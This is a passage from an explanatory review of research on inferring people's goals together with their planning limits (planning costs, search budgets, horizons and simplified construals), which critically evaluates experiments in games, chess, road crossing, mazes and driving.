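The five-cost model's success is therefore good evidence that people differ, but poor evidence that any one person experiences all five costs. The individual results also make it unclear whether the method measures only costs of thinking, because the cost of moving a mouse best explained the largest group. The final locations are also the furthest from the centre of the screen, so someone who avoids long mouse movements can look like someone who avoids thinking ahead. Felso suggests using a layout that separates the two, or letting people ask for an amount aloud.

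Some weights may also reflect a strategy rather than a cost. The average weight for non-backward search was 4.3 on the map with the largest amounts at the end, where working backwards helps, but 1.2 on the map with the largest amounts at the start. Different people played the two maps, but there is no obvious reason why one group would find other search orders so much harder. More likely, people had learned to search in the order that suited their map, and this appeared in the model as a cost.

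Felso kept the five-cost model anyway because it was more suitable for fitting everyone with the same model, and because the method recovered its weights fairly well in simulations. Choosing the best model for each person, or averaging over models, did not recover simulated players' weights significantly better.

### Can the method recover weights that are already known?

To check the method, Felso simulated players with the weights inferred in the first experiment and tried to recover those weights from 20 games per player. The table shows how closely the recovered weights matched the true ones, and the average width of the 95% range on the scale from 0 to 10.

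| Weight | Correlation with true weight | Width of range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.88 | 2.0 |
| Depth | 0.77 | 2.3 |
| Non-backward search | 0.71 | 6.6 |
| Non-forward search | 0.69 | 4.6 |
| Effort | 0.54 | 4.5 |

The ranges contained the true weight at least 95% of the time, but several were so wide that they could only distinguish extreme cases. The test was also the easiest possible, because the simulated players planned exactly as the model assumes.

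The second experiment tested the method on 335 people by making planning more costly for them. After each click, they had to wait before they could do anything else. The wait in seconds was

assigned depth weight × step + assigned effort weight

with a depth weight of 0, 2, 5 or 10 and an effort weight of 2, 5 or 10. With weights of 5 and 2, for example, a player waited 7 seconds after a first-step look and 17 after a final-step look. Each person also played 15 games without delays, which showed how they planned normally.

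The delays reduced the average number of amounts people uncovered per game from 3.6 to 1.7. People assigned a higher depth weight made fewer final-step looks, but a higher assigned effort weight did not lead to significantly fewer looks.

The inferred depth weight rose too, but only from 1.1 to 1.6 on average. Felso then tried to predict each person's assigned weights from all of their inferred ones, with and without delays. The predictions explained 13% of the variation in the assigned depth weight and none of the variation in the assigned effort weight. For people left out of the fitting, the typical error in the predicted depth weight was 4.0. Guessing the average for everyone would have given an error of about 3.8 if the four depth weights were equally common. In a separate test, however, the squared errors were significantly smaller than the variance of the assigned weights, so the method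 may be slightly better than guessing.

The method classified people's assigned depth weight as high or low with 70% accuracy, where guessing would score 50%. For the effort weight, it scored 51%. The 70% figure is the basis for the claim in the dissertation's abstract that the method can reliably recover differences in the depth weight for around 70% of people, but classifying a weight as high or low is an easier task than that.

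It may be unfair to expect an observer to recover the cost exactly, because nobody knows how many game dollars a second of waiting is worth to each person. A patient person might treat a 10-second delay as a small cost. But an observer who only needs to tell high costs from low ones will still misjudge three people in ten. The observer in this experiment also had the advantage of a record of the same person planning without the added cost, which would rarely be available elsewhere.

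### Do the weights predict anything outside the game?

If the weights measure something lasting about a person, they should be related to how she plans elsewhere. In the third experiment, 710 people played the game, took two reasoning tests and filled in questionnaires about planning, impulsiveness, regrets, life satisfaction and psychiatric symptoms. Felso registered the hypotheses in advance.

The inferred weights and temperature did not significantly improve the prediction of any of the 15 scores after Felso accounted for age, gender and performance on one of the reasoning tests. The study had a 97% chance of detecting the fairly small effect that Felso had planned for, so a lack of participants probably doesn't explain the result. The Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, came closest to significance. A simple count of a player's clicks at each step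 did predict this score, so the cost model added nothing useful here.

In an exploratory analysis, older people had slightly higher depth weights. The relationship disappeared when Felso removed 41 people who always searched forwards from the start. Some of them may have thought they had to click in the order the spider walks. If so, an observer using this method would have read their misunderstanding as a cost of thinking ahead.

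The null results may have arisen because people describe their own planning inaccurately, or because the game is too unlike planning a career or a budget. A person's weights may also change from one day to the next, which nobody has tested. Until someone does, an observer has little reason to expect that a cost measured in the game will predict how far ahead the same person plans when walking through town.

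### High cost or low interest?

The method also depends on knowing what the rewards are worth to the player. In the first experiment, $5 in the game earned one cent, so even a $48 reward was worth only about ten cents. A player who doesn't care about ten cents will stop planning early, and the method will estimate a high planning cost for her. An observer who must also infer the rewards has a harder problem, because doubling both the rewards and the costs leaves the best plan unchanged.

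Felso tried adding two more weights, for how much people discount later rewards and how quickly larger amounts lose their appeal. The new model fitted the clicks better, even allowing for its extra weights. However, the number of final-step looks its simulated players made correlated at only 0.23 with real people's, compared with 0.59 for the five-cost model. Felso therefore kept only the costs, but the better fit is a reason to suspect that some apparent costs are really a lack of interest.

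If a player stops planning early because adding up the paths is hard work, a running total for each path might help her. If she stops because she doesn't expect to earn much, it would make more sense to tell her what good planning could earn. Felso proposes using the inferred weights to choose between these kinds of help, but has not tested the idea.

### Estimating costs without clicks

Outside the laboratory, people rarely leave a record of each thing they consider. An observer can instead change how much thinking people can do and see how their choices change. *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time* (2016) gave people puzzles with different time limits, then used their choices to estimate separately the resources available to them and the utilities of the options. Varying the time limit helps separate the two because it should affect how well people choose, but not what they prefer.

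Economists have a related method based on rational inattention, which assumes that the cost of information depends on how much uncertainty it removes. Rawat and Rust describe how the method can recover both a person's rewards and the cost of information from choices alone. The accuracy of the estimate depends on that assumption about cost.

A single number may also be too simple a measure of planning cost. *Anticipated replanning costs influence resource-rational adaptation of planning depth in probabilistic environments*, a 2025 preprint, varied the cost of changing plans later. When replanning was more costly, people planned less far ahead at the start, apparently to limit the total cost. An observer who saw only the initial plan could wrongly conclude that these people find all planning difficult, when they are saving effort for later.

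Speech can also provide traces of thinking. In *Reading Cognition as Decisions Unfold in Words*, Kang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied 400 older adults who described aloud how they would walk around a supermarket to buy the ingredients for a dish. A language model turned each transcript into a route on a grid. The researchers then separately estimated how consistently each person chose good moves and how much speech, pausing and conversation with the assessor each part of the route involved, so two people who take the same route can have different results.

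To test this, Kang and colleagues simulated pairs of shoppers whose totals for speech and pauses matched on average but whose underlying behaviour differed. The totals alone did not distinguish the two kinds of shopper, but the new method did so almost perfectly. However, effort in this model measures how much someone talks and hesitates compared with what is usual for that part of the task. It does not influence which way the person goes, so it can't show whether they would accept a longer route to avoid thinking.

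Kim and colleagues use only people's actions in the road-crossing and driving tasks. Two measures based on how far ahead people seemed to plan were correlated with their self-reported anxiety and motor impulsivity (a tendency to act without thinking). This looks more promising than Felso's null results, but the groups were small. The model also estimates planning depth rather than its cost, so a short planning depth could mean that looking further was difficult or wasn't worth doing.

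## Can an observer infer how far ahead an agent planned as well as what it wants?

Felso could estimate how costly planning was for each player because Felso already knew what every outcome in the spider game was worth. Someone watching the walker doesn't know how much she likes each café or how far ahead she plans, but can use joint inference to estimate both from the same behaviour.

Suppose the observer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that she prefers the worse café, and that she is equally likely to look only two turnings ahead or at least three. On Monday she walks past the side streets that lead to the good café, three turnings away. On Tuesday she is in another part of town, where an equally good café is one turning away and a worse one is further along the road. She goes to the good one. In the table, the assumed chance that she does what her taste and planning depth imply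 is 95% on each walk.

| Taste and planning depth | Before | After Monday | After Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, three turnings or more | 45% | 4% | 5% |
| Ordinary, two turnings | 45% | 78% | 94% |
| Unusual, three turnings or more | 5% | 9% | 0.5% |
| Unusual, two turnings | 5% | 9% | 0.5% |

Monday's walk raises the chance that she has unusual taste only to 17%, because short planning explains the walk equally well. Tuesday's walk lowers it to 1%. The observer can then be fairly sure that she missed Monday's café because she didn't look far enough ahead, if her taste and planning depth were the same on both days.

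### Adding up the possible budgets

The latent inference budget model of Jacob and colleagues, which they introduced with the argument about two mazes, uses the same reasoning on a larger scale. "Latent" means hidden, and the inference budget is the agent's planning budget. The probability of an action is

P(a | s) = Σ P(b | person) × P(a | s, R, b), over all budgets b

where R is the reward function and P(b | person) is how often this person uses each budget. The budget can change from one action to the next. The observer looks for the reward function and the budget probabilities that together best explain all the actions. Several people can share a reward function, such as winning at chess, and still have different budgets.

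To compute the sum, the observer needs the result of the agent's search under every possible budget. Jacob and colleagues get all these results from one search by using anytime algorithms, which can stop after any step and still give an answer. A 20-step search produces the answers for every budget from 1 to 20, whereas simulating each budget separately would take 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 steps. The observer still has to repeat the search whenever it revises its guess about the rewards.

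### Mazes, colours and chess

Jacob and colleagues first tried the method on simulated agents in mazes with five exits, each with its own reward. The agents searched 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. They judged each square they could reach by its distance from the exits and the exits' rewards, ignoring walls. The observer knew all of this except the rewards and how many steps ahead each agent searched.

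The method predicted 44% of the agents' moves, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model and 16% for a model with every agent's budget fixed at 20. It also recovered the budgets almost perfectly, while the Boltzmann model's estimates of β hardly differed between agents.

These agents planned exactly as the observer assumed, so the test shows only that the method works when its theory of planning is correct. The Boltzmann model was also a weak baseline, since it did worse than the 25% accuracy expected from guessing one of the four directions at random. Jacob and colleagues attribute the new method's remaining errors to the rewards it inferred. If they are right, an observer can know an agent's budget almost exactly and still be wrong about what the agent wants.

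The second test used 46,994 rounds of a game in which one person describes a colour and another picks it out from three. A literal speaker chooses a word that fits the colour. A more strategic speaker also considers how the listener will interpret the word, and might call a purple patch "blue" if another patch is more obviously purple. The budget here is the number of steps of this reasoning.

This is the only one of the three tests that scores an inference about what a real person had in mind, in this case the colour a speaker meant. The method did not clearly improve accuracy. With separate budgets for players of different skill, it identified the right colour 84.0% of the time, compared with 83.9% for a Boltzmann version. With separate budgets for different levels of difficulty, it scored 82.7%, compared with 83.5% for the Boltzmann version. A model of purely literal speakers scored 83.3%,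 so a better theory of planning had little room to improve accuracy.

The inferred budgets made sense, however. The weakest players fitted a purely literal model, while stronger players seemed to mix literal and strategic descriptions. The Boltzmann version's estimates of β did not show as clear a pattern.

In chess, everyone wants to win, so the observer only has to infer how much a player searches. Jacob and colleagues trained a neural network on about six million moves to judge positions and suggest likely moves. They then used about 75,000 further moves to estimate how much players of different strengths search. The resulting model predicted 44.17% of moves. The best existing approach, which varies how much the search relies on its own calculations rather than on the moves people typically play, predicted 43.77%. A network that imitated players without searching predicted 42.06%.

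The inferred budgets were larger for stronger players, for players facing stronger opponents, and for games with more time per move. An observer could therefore use them to judge how carefully someone is playing, even though they improve the predictions by less than half a percentage point.

### Letting the depth change with the situation

In the mazes, each simulated agent had one budget for the whole task. In their study of pedestrians and drivers, Kim and colleagues instead let planning depth vary with the situation.

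The method builds on adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which trains two programs against each other. A simulated agent learns to imitate the person, while a discriminator learns to tell the agent's behaviour from the person's. The discriminator contains a reward function that rates the person's typical actions highly, and the simulated agent learns by maximising that reward. The standard version assumes that the agent plans over the whole task.

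Kim and colleagues replace the single simulated agent with four that share one reward function but look different distances ahead. For people crossing a road, the depths are 2, 3, 5 and 10 moves. For people driving on a highway, they are 12, 16, 20 and 24 time steps, or between 2.4 and 4.8 seconds. A "router" then gives each depth h a probability in each state:

π(a | s) = Σ p(h | s) π_h(a | s), over all depths h

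For example, the router can put most of the weight on the shortest depth when a car is close and on a longer depth when the road is clear.

The next table shows how often each model's most likely action matched the person's action in episodes outside the training data. The per-episode version uses the same four policies but sets the probabilities at the start of each episode and keeps them fixed.

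| Model | Crossing a road (52 people) | Highway driving (47 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial IRL | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One fixed depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Depth probabilities fixed for each episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Depth probabilities that vary with the state | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Plain imitation, with no reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |

More than half of the improvement in road crossing came from using a single depth of five moves. Letting the depth vary within an episode improved on the per-episode version by another three percentage points in road crossing and about four on the highway.

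That comparison may exaggerate the benefit on the highway, because the first moment of an episode is a poor guide to the rest of it. In one training run, Kim and colleagues tried giving all four depths equal weight throughout. This scored 68.8%, compared with 67.4% for the per-episode version, 62.4% for the standard method and 72.0% for the full method. An observer who did not try to infer when people looked further ahead could therefore get two-thirds of the full method's improvement over the standard method.

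Plain imitation predicted people's actions best in both tasks. On the highway, drivers kept their speed and lane 79.4% of the time, so always predicting "do nothing" would have scored as well as imitation and better than any model that inferred rewards.

Kim and colleagues also measured the probability that each model assigned to the person's actual action. The standard method often assigned it a probability near zero, which would badly mislead an observer using Bayes' rule. The new method did much better, but its scores correspond to a typical probability of only about 21% for crossing a road and 22% for driving, compared with 20% if all five possible actions were treated as equally likely. Plain imitation reached 39% for crossing a road and 54% for driving.

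The new method better reproduced the outcomes of the road-crossing game. When the simulated agents played by themselves, the standard method's agents crossed safely 27 percentage points more often than the people they were modelled on. The new method reduced this gap to 8 points. Agents trained by plain imitation crossed safely 14 points less often than people. Shorter planning seems to reproduce some of the failures of real pedestrians that a far-sighted agent avoids.

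### Did the inferred rewards change?

The new and standard methods inferred similar rewards, with average correlations of about 0.75 for crossing a road and 0.86 for driving. Repeated runs of the same method also gave somewhat different rewards. For crossing a road, they correlated at about 0.80 with the new method and 0.85 with the standard one, and for driving, at 0.87 and 0.83. Changing the theory of planning therefore changed the inferred rewards only slightly more than rerunning the same method did for crossing a road, and little or no more for driving.

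The agreement between the two methods may suggest that the standard one finds much the same goals despite its unrealistic assumption about planning, but both could be wrong. Kim and colleagues do not treat either set of rewards as the person's true reward function. In training, they also gave the simulated agents in both methods the same additional penalties for collisions, so neither observer had to infer from scratch that people want to avoid being hit.

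The agreement may also come partly from the way these methods extract a reward. In the new method, the discriminator estimates the probability that an action came from the person as

D(s, a) = exp r(s, a) / (exp r(s, a) + π(a | s))

where π is the simulated agent's policy. If the person and the simulated agent visit the same states equally often, the best possible discriminator has r(s, a) equal to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes action a in state s. This is true however far ahead the simulated agent looks. The standard method adds another term to the formula, but its rewards stayed similar when Kim and colleagues removed it (correlations of 0.81 and 0.89).

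However, the learned rewards sometimes favoured a different action from the one people took most often. Kim and colleagues divided the road-crossing states into ten groups by whether the person was on the road and how close the nearest car was. Both methods' rewards favoured moving forward over waiting in all ten groups, although people waited more often than they moved forward in six of them. A preference for moving forward is a sensible inference about someone who wants to cross but has to let a car pass.

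Kim and colleagues learned the reward function while giving all four depths equal weight everywhere, and fitted the router only afterwards, so the router's estimates of where a person looks further ahead can't change the inferred reward. They tried training everything together for road crossing, but this predicted actions less accurately, by between four and five percentage points on the training episodes.

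A more direct test would compare the inferred rewards with what the observer already knows about people's goals. The road-crossing game could provide a benchmark, because it gives points for progress and for finishing early, and the penalty for a collision depends on the colour of the car. If accounting for limited foresight improves goal inference, the new method should recover the relative sizes of these rewards and penalties more accurately than the standard one.

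### Is the inferred depth a trait of the person?

The links with anxiety and impulsivity are weak evidence that the inferred depth is a real feature of someone's planning. People whose depth varied more between situations reported less anxiety, but the correlation (−0.30) accounts for only about 9% of the variation in anxiety. When Kim and colleagues adjusted for how well people played, the correlation fell to −0.23 and was no longer statistically significant. When they used a version of the router that predicted people's actions slightly better, there was almost no correlation with anxiety (−0.08).

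They also simulated people who mixed the planning depths in the same proportions in every state. A correlation of similar size still appeared, so it doesn't have to come from people adjusting how far ahead they plan to suit the situation.

To test for a link with impulsivity, Kim and colleagues measured how much planning depth changed near a vehicle. On average, pedestrians appeared to look less far ahead there, while drivers appeared to look further ahead. More impulsive people tended to show larger changes in the same directions, but only the drivers' correlation was significant, at 0.29, or 0.42 after allowing for how well they played. The drivers' measure was also unstable, as their ranking correlated with the original at only about 0.20 when Kim and colleagues repeated the training.

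The router selects the mixture of policies that best predicts a person's actions, but the policies differ in their habits as well as in how far ahead they plan. In road crossing, the short-sighted policies wait more often near a car, while the far-sighted ones more often step back or sideways. A person who simply likes to wait could therefore look like someone who plans only a few moves ahead. Kim and colleagues suggest testing the measure by changing how far ahead people can plan, for example with time pressure.

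### Short planning or impatience?

A person who plans only a few steps ahead can resemble someone who cares little about the future. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) often represents both with the discount factor γ. Yao and co-workers (2024), for example, infer a separate discount factor for each agent and a reward function shared by all agents. But a short planning horizon and a low discount factor lead to different choices.

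Suppose an agent looks exactly three steps ahead, counts every reward within that distance in full and ignores everything beyond it. It faces two choices:

- 1 point after one step, or 2 points after three steps. It sees both rewards and takes the 2 points.
- 1 point after one step, or 10 points after four steps. It doesn't see the 10 points, so it takes the 1 point.

An agent that discounts the future would make the first choice only if 2γ³ > γ, which requires γ to be above 0.71. It would make the second only if 10γ⁴ < γ, which requires γ to be below 0.46. No single discount factor explains both. Kim and colleagues prove the general result, which holds because discounting shrinks distant rewards but never reduces them to zero.

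An observer who explains a short planning horizon as heavy discounting mistakes a limit on planning for a preference. This mistake matters if the observer wants to help. Telling an impatient agent about the 10 points changes nothing, because it already knows about them and would rather not wait, but an agent with a short horizon would welcome the information.

Unlike this agent, each policy in Kim and colleagues' method adds up the reward over its own number of steps and then uses a learned estimate for all later reward, as in the plan-until-habit model. A three-step policy could therefore pursue the 10 points if its estimate included them. If all the estimates were perfect, the four depths would evaluate actions the same way on average. The inferred depth therefore describes how much a policy relies on rewards it adds up directly, and rewards beyond that depth can still affect its choices.

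### Fixed horizons and levels of reasoning

An observer's model sometimes uses a short horizon to save computation rather than to represent a limit on the agent. Barnes and colleagues did this in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), their study of travellers' route preferences. A model in which travellers choose among routes with some randomness is robust, but it takes a lot of computation on a map with hundreds of millions of states. A planner that always returns the single best route takes much less.

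Their method, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning, uses the slower model for the first few steps of a route and the faster planner for the rest. Researchers can lengthen the horizon to make the method more robust or shorten it to make it faster. According to Kim and colleagues, a horizon of ten steps predicted routes at least as well as an infinite one.

This doesn't show that drivers look only ten steps ahead, because a planner that needs less computation still finds the rest of the route. The model also uses the same horizon for every driver. The study's better route recommendations came from the whole system, including its techniques for handling such a large map, so they are not evidence that modelling limited foresight reveals what drivers want.

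Tian, Tomizuka and Sun (2021) infer the reward function together with a different kind of limit, which is how deeply a person reasons about what others will do. They study situations with several agents, including real driving. A driver joining a motorway might assume that the car behind will keep its speed, or might expect its driver to notice and slow down. A driver who makes the first assumption might wait for a larger gap, and an observer could mistake this shallower reasoning for a stronger dislike of risk. As Kim and colleagues point out, the method keeps each person's level of reasoning the same throughout a trajectory. It therefore can't represent a driver who thinks carefully while joining the motorway and then stops paying attention.

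### Inferring goals from failed plans

In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested whether an observer who allows for limited search identifies the right goal. In one of their puzzles, an agent has to unlock doors to reach one of three gems, and each key works only once. The agent wants the blue gem and uses its first key on a door that brings it closer, and only then finds that it cannot get any further. A perfect planner with the same goal would have collected two other keys first, so an observer who assumes perfect planning would wrongly rule out the blue gem.

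In the model, the agent draws a random search budget, the number of states it will explore before acting. It searches for a promising place to go, follows that partial plan, and plans again when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens. The observer's algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search, keeps a collection of guesses, each combining a goal with a partial plan. As the agent moves, the algorithm gives more weight to the guesses that fit the route so far. It extends a plan only when the agent has gone further than that plan covers, so it doesn't have to work out a complete plan for every goal in advance.

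The table shows how often each observer ranked the true goal first after seeing three-quarters of a route. The last column is for a Boltzmann observer that received the whole route beforehand so it could focus its calculations on the relevant states.

| Task | Possible goals | Limited search | Boltzmann | Boltzmann, given the route beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi journeys | 3 | 67% | 92% | 86% |
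| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Attacks on computer servers | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% |

The ordinary Boltzmann observer did no better than guessing on the gem and server tasks, mainly because it couldn't finish its calculations. When given the route, it was more accurate than the limited-search observer in all four tasks. Much of the new method's advantage at this stage therefore comes from needing less computation rather than from a better theory of how agents plan.

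Modeling limited search helped more earlier in the gem puzzles. After a quarter of the route, the limited-search observer identified the right gem 74% of the time, compared with 44% for the Boltzmann observer that had received the route. In the limited-search model, the randomness is in the planning, so a few actions that fit a plan can be strong evidence for the goal behind it. The model's inferences also correlated more strongly with those of eight people who judged ten routes (0.89 compared with 0.51).

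The limited-search model generated many of the test routes, using the same settings as the observer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore also tried routes from five people, and the method identified the right goal 79% of the time for the gems and 73% for the words. This suggests that the observer's account of planning does not have to be exact.

The method needs a reasonable assumption about how persistent the agent is, because the observer fixes this in advance instead of learning it. The standard setting implies an average search of about 38 states. When Zhi-Xuan and colleagues simulated agents with a setting that implies about 8, accuracy on the gems fell from 73% to 53%. Part of this drop may reflect how erratic those agents were.

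Sequential Inverse Plan Search chooses from a short list of goals. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) applies a similar idea to robots that infer a person's goal from one to three demonstrations. The goal can be as complicated as putting all the utensils in a pot upright and in order of size. An AI model that handles images and text proposes possible goals as short computer programs. A planner then scores each goal by how sensible the person's actions would be for achieving it. A detour counts as evidence for an extra step in the task only if the person could have taken a more direct route.

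In a simulated world of coloured shapes, a robot that used these scores completed new versions of 25 arrangement tasks 59% of the time after three demonstrations, compared with 22% without the scores. On a real robot arm, the method inferred the correct intention in three of four tasks with the scores and in none without them. These results show that it helps to ask whether an action made sense for a goal, but they don't include a comparison with an observer who assumes perfect planning.

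Zandonati and colleagues use one Boltzmann model for the choice of strategy and another for the movements that carry it out, but they do not infer how far ahead the person searched. Their method rates a strategy higher when there are many easy ways to carry it out, so it makes some allowance for physical difficulty but none for the difficulty of thinking of the strategy. Someone who overlooks an easy shortcut can therefore appear to have had a reason for taking the longer route.

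## Can an observer infer which details an agent left out?

An agent that searches many steps ahead may still take a longer route if its construal leaves out the shortcut. An observer can allow for this by inferring the construal as well as the goal. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) calls this the inverse construal problem.

Their example is another walk for coffee. Alice much prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but the bakery is in a courtyard surrounded by buildings. Some of the buildings are unlocked, so she could cut through one, but if she doesn't notice this, she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knew will conclude that she prefers fast food.

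### Inferring the reward and the construal together

Standard IRL estimates only the reward function R:

P(R | path) ∝ P(path | R, T) × P(R)

Here T stands for the real transition probabilities, under which Alice can walk through an unlocked building. The observer assumes that she planned with these. In inverse construal, the observer assumes that she planned with a construal T̃, which may be simpler than the real task, and estimates both unknowns:

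P(R, T̃ | path) ∝ P(path | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃)

In both formulas, the agent plans with some random error, and the probability of the path is the product of the probabilities of its actions. To infer what Alice wants, the observer takes each reward function and adds up its probability over all the construals she might have had.

Rane and colleagues tested this with mazes made of notched blocks, similar to those that Ho and colleagues used to study outdated construals. Each block is a three-by-three square of dark blue cells, and some blocks have light blue notches that an agent can walk through. Every maze has a pink goal and a yellow goal. The researchers simulated four kinds of agent. Each agent preferred either the pink or the yellow goal, and either noticed the notches or treated every block as solid. Each kind completed three mazes.

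The difficult case is the agent that prefers pink but misses the notches. Only one maze has a route to the pink goal that doesn't use a notch, so this agent goes to yellow in the other two. Suppose an observer thinks the four kinds of agent are equally likely, looks only at which goal the agent reached, and assumes that 95% of the time an agent goes to the goal its preference and construal imply. The table compares this observer's beliefs with those of an observer who assumes the agent noticed the notches.

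| Kind of agent | Goals it should reach | Belief, joint inference | Belief, reward only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers pink, notices notches | Pink, pink, pink | 0.3% | 5% |
| Prefers pink, misses notches | Pink, yellow, yellow | 90% | – |
| Prefers yellow, notices notches | Yellow, yellow, yellow | 5% | 95% |
| Prefers yellow, misses notches | Yellow, yellow, yellow | 5% | – |

Rane and colleagues found the same pattern with full paths. Joint inference correctly identified pink as the preferred goal, while inference over the reward alone gave yellow a high probability. For the other three kinds of agent, both methods identified the preference correctly. The paper also cites a theoretical bound on the loss from assuming the wrong transition probabilities, and the mazes show that this loss can occur.

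Joint inference succeeded because in one maze the agent could reach pink without going through a notch. If the observer in the table had seen only the other two mazes, its belief that the agent preferred pink would have been 33%, because an agent that wants pink but misses the notches goes to the same goal as one that wants yellow. Seeing more mazes like those two would not raise the figure. The exact path could help a little. If the agent walked round a block that it could have cut through, it probably missed the notch. The observer would then be left with two kinds of agent that behave identically, and its belief in pink would return to the initial 50%.

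### Do people make the same inference?

A hundred people watched replays of the four agents' paths. For each agent, they judged two statements true or false: that it realised it could walk through notches, and that it preferred pink to yellow.

| Kind of agent | People who were right about its preference |
|---|---|
| Prefers pink, notices notches | 99% |
| Prefers pink, misses notches | 70% |
| Prefers yellow, notices notches | 98% |
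| Prefers yellow, misses notches | 98% |

In the difficult case, most people concluded the agent preferred the goal it had visited less often. Only 2% said the agent who wanted yellow preferred pink, so people weren't just giving the benefit of the doubt to any agent that missed the notches. In a later version of the paper, Rane, Ho and colleagues (2024) report that the difference between these two cases was statistically significant.

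However, the instructions gave people a lot of help. They explained that notches can be hard to see, that some agents might not be paying attention to them, and that every agent goes to its preferred colour if it thinks it can get there. People also practised first. The study therefore shows that most people can use this explanation once they have heard it, but not that they would think of it unprompted. Even with this help, 30% got the difficult case wrong.

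The researchers also correlated people's answers about the preferred goal with each model's. The correlation was 0.970 for joint inference and 0.757 for inference over the reward alone, but each figure rests on only four points, one for each kind of agent. The difference comes entirely from the difficult case. A program that gave the right answer with complete certainty in all four cases would also score 0.970, and one that was equally certain but wrong only in the difficult case would score 0.757. The correlations therefore add almost nothing to the percentages in the table, and they don't show that joint inference was unsure where people were unsure.

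### How likely was the agent to consider a detail?

To use inverse construal, an observer needs to list the possible construals and judge how plausible each one is. Rane and colleagues needed only two, one with notches and one without. They say such a simple list would clearly be inadequate in real settings, which have countless more features.

The theory of value-guided construal can help, because it predicts that an agent will usually consider a detail if doing so improves its plan enough to be worth the effort. Take the walker who is hurrying to the station and goes through the muddy park, although the canal path is two minutes faster. Suppose one person in ten likes the park enough to go that way whatever obstacles they considered, and everyone else chooses a construal by the earlier formula with α = 1.

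With a penalty of 1 for each detail considered, 27% of these other people go through the park, because they consider the market but not the mud. Seeing the walker there raises the observer's belief that she loves the park from 10% to 29%. With a penalty of 3 per detail, 66% of the others go through the park, and the observer's belief rises only to 14%.

Some methods don't need a list of construals. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) estimates an expert's reward function together with the expert's own model of how the world works. The observer decides beforehand how accurate that model is likely to be. The paper's algorithms outperformed the best existing ones on simulated movement tasks. This approach can represent many kinds of mistaken belief, but it doesn't explain why the expert holds them, so it is less useful for predicting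 what the expert would overlook in other situations.

People can also lose sight of something they care about. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee, for example, might concentrate on keeping the cup level and forget to keep it away from a laptop. The robot in *Robots That Know What to Ask* requests extra demonstrations and assumes that the person had the same values throughout. It gives the neglected feature a low β in the original demonstrations, so those demonstrations have little influence on its estimate of how much the person cares about the laptop. If it simply pooled the original and extra demonstrations, it would treat the person's earlier carelessness as evidence that the laptop didn't matter much.

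### Inferring what a driver tends to ignore

In attention-aware inverse planning, which Banerjee and colleagues introduced, the observer already knows what a driver wants and infers what kinds of object the driver tends to notice or ignore. These tendencies are the biases H in the earlier rule for choosing a construal, such as the Californian driver's habit of ignoring ice. Banerjee and colleagues write H as a weighted sum:

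H(s, c) = Σ λᵢ φᵢ(s, c), over all biases i

For the ice bias, φ is the number of visible ice patches in the construal. A negative λ makes the driver more likely to leave ice out, and a positive λ makes the driver more likely to include it, even when it has no effect on the route.

The observer looks for the weights that make the driver's behaviour most probable:

λ\* = argmax Σ P(c | s₁, λ) ∏ π_c(aₜ | sₜ), with the sum over all construals c and the product over all steps t

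For each construal, the observer calculates how probable the whole drive would be if the driver had planned with it, then multiplies this by the chance that a driver with these weights would have chosen that construal at the start, s₁. The observer then adds up the results. Because the driver keeps one construal for the whole drive, a swerve near the end can reveal which construal the driver chose at the start.

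Banerjee and colleagues first tried this in DrivingWorld, a small grid in which a car moves up the road towards a goal worth 100 points. Each move subtracts 1 or 2 points. Hitting a traffic cone subtracts 10, while hitting a parked car subtracts 100 and ends the drive. Ice has no penalty of its own, but the car has a 40% chance of slipping sideways on it, possibly into something else.

The simulation included 1,000 drivers, each with randomly chosen weights between −50 and 50 for cones, ice and parked cars. Every driver completed 125 drives, five on each of 25 roads. The observer recovered the weights for cones and ice well across a range of values, but was less accurate about parked cars.

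### Why are the most dangerous biases harder to infer?

The simulated drivers weigh their biases against the consequences of ignoring something. When a driver chooses between two construals that differ only in whether they include one object, the odds of including it are exp(G + λ). Here G is how much including the object improves the expected result, after subtracting a penalty for considering it, and λ is the driver's bias toward including it.

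Suppose a cone is in the way. Considering it saves 10 points, minus 2 for swerving around it and 1 for the effort of considering it, so G is 7. If a parked car is there instead, considering it avoids the 100-point penalty and keeps the 100 points at the goal, minus the same 3 points, so G is 197.

| Weight λ | Chance of considering the cone | Chance of considering the parked car |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 100% |
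| −5 | 88% | 100% |
| −10 | 5% | 100% |
| −50 | 0% | 100% |

A driver with a weight of −50 for parked cars therefore avoids this one as reliably as a driver with no bias. If the parked car is well away from the route, the bias affects whether the driver considers it, but not how the driver steers. In both cases, the observer learns almost nothing about the bias.

Watching a driver on different roads helps an observer estimate the driver's bias because the stakes differ. If a driver with the same bias against cones and icy patches hits a cone when G is 7 but steers around an icy patch when G is 30, that bias is probably between −30 and −7. To learn about parked cars in the same way, the observer would need roads where hitting one mattered much less.

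This difficulty arises because the model assumes that drivers judge danger accurately when they choose a construal. In the example, a driver would need a weight of −197 to miss the parked car half the time. Real drivers sometimes overlook a serious hazard because they are tired or looking at a phone. An observer using this model could explain the resulting crash only by inferring an extremely strong bias against noticing parked cars, which would poorly predict how the same driver behaves when alert.

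### Could extra rewards explain the same driving?

An observer who uses standard IRL has to find another explanation for why a driver ignored ice, such as that the driver likes ice, makes random errors or doesn't care much about the future. Banerjee and colleagues tested whether these explanations could reproduce the behaviour of a driver with a weight of −10 for ice, 10 for cones and 0 for parked cars.

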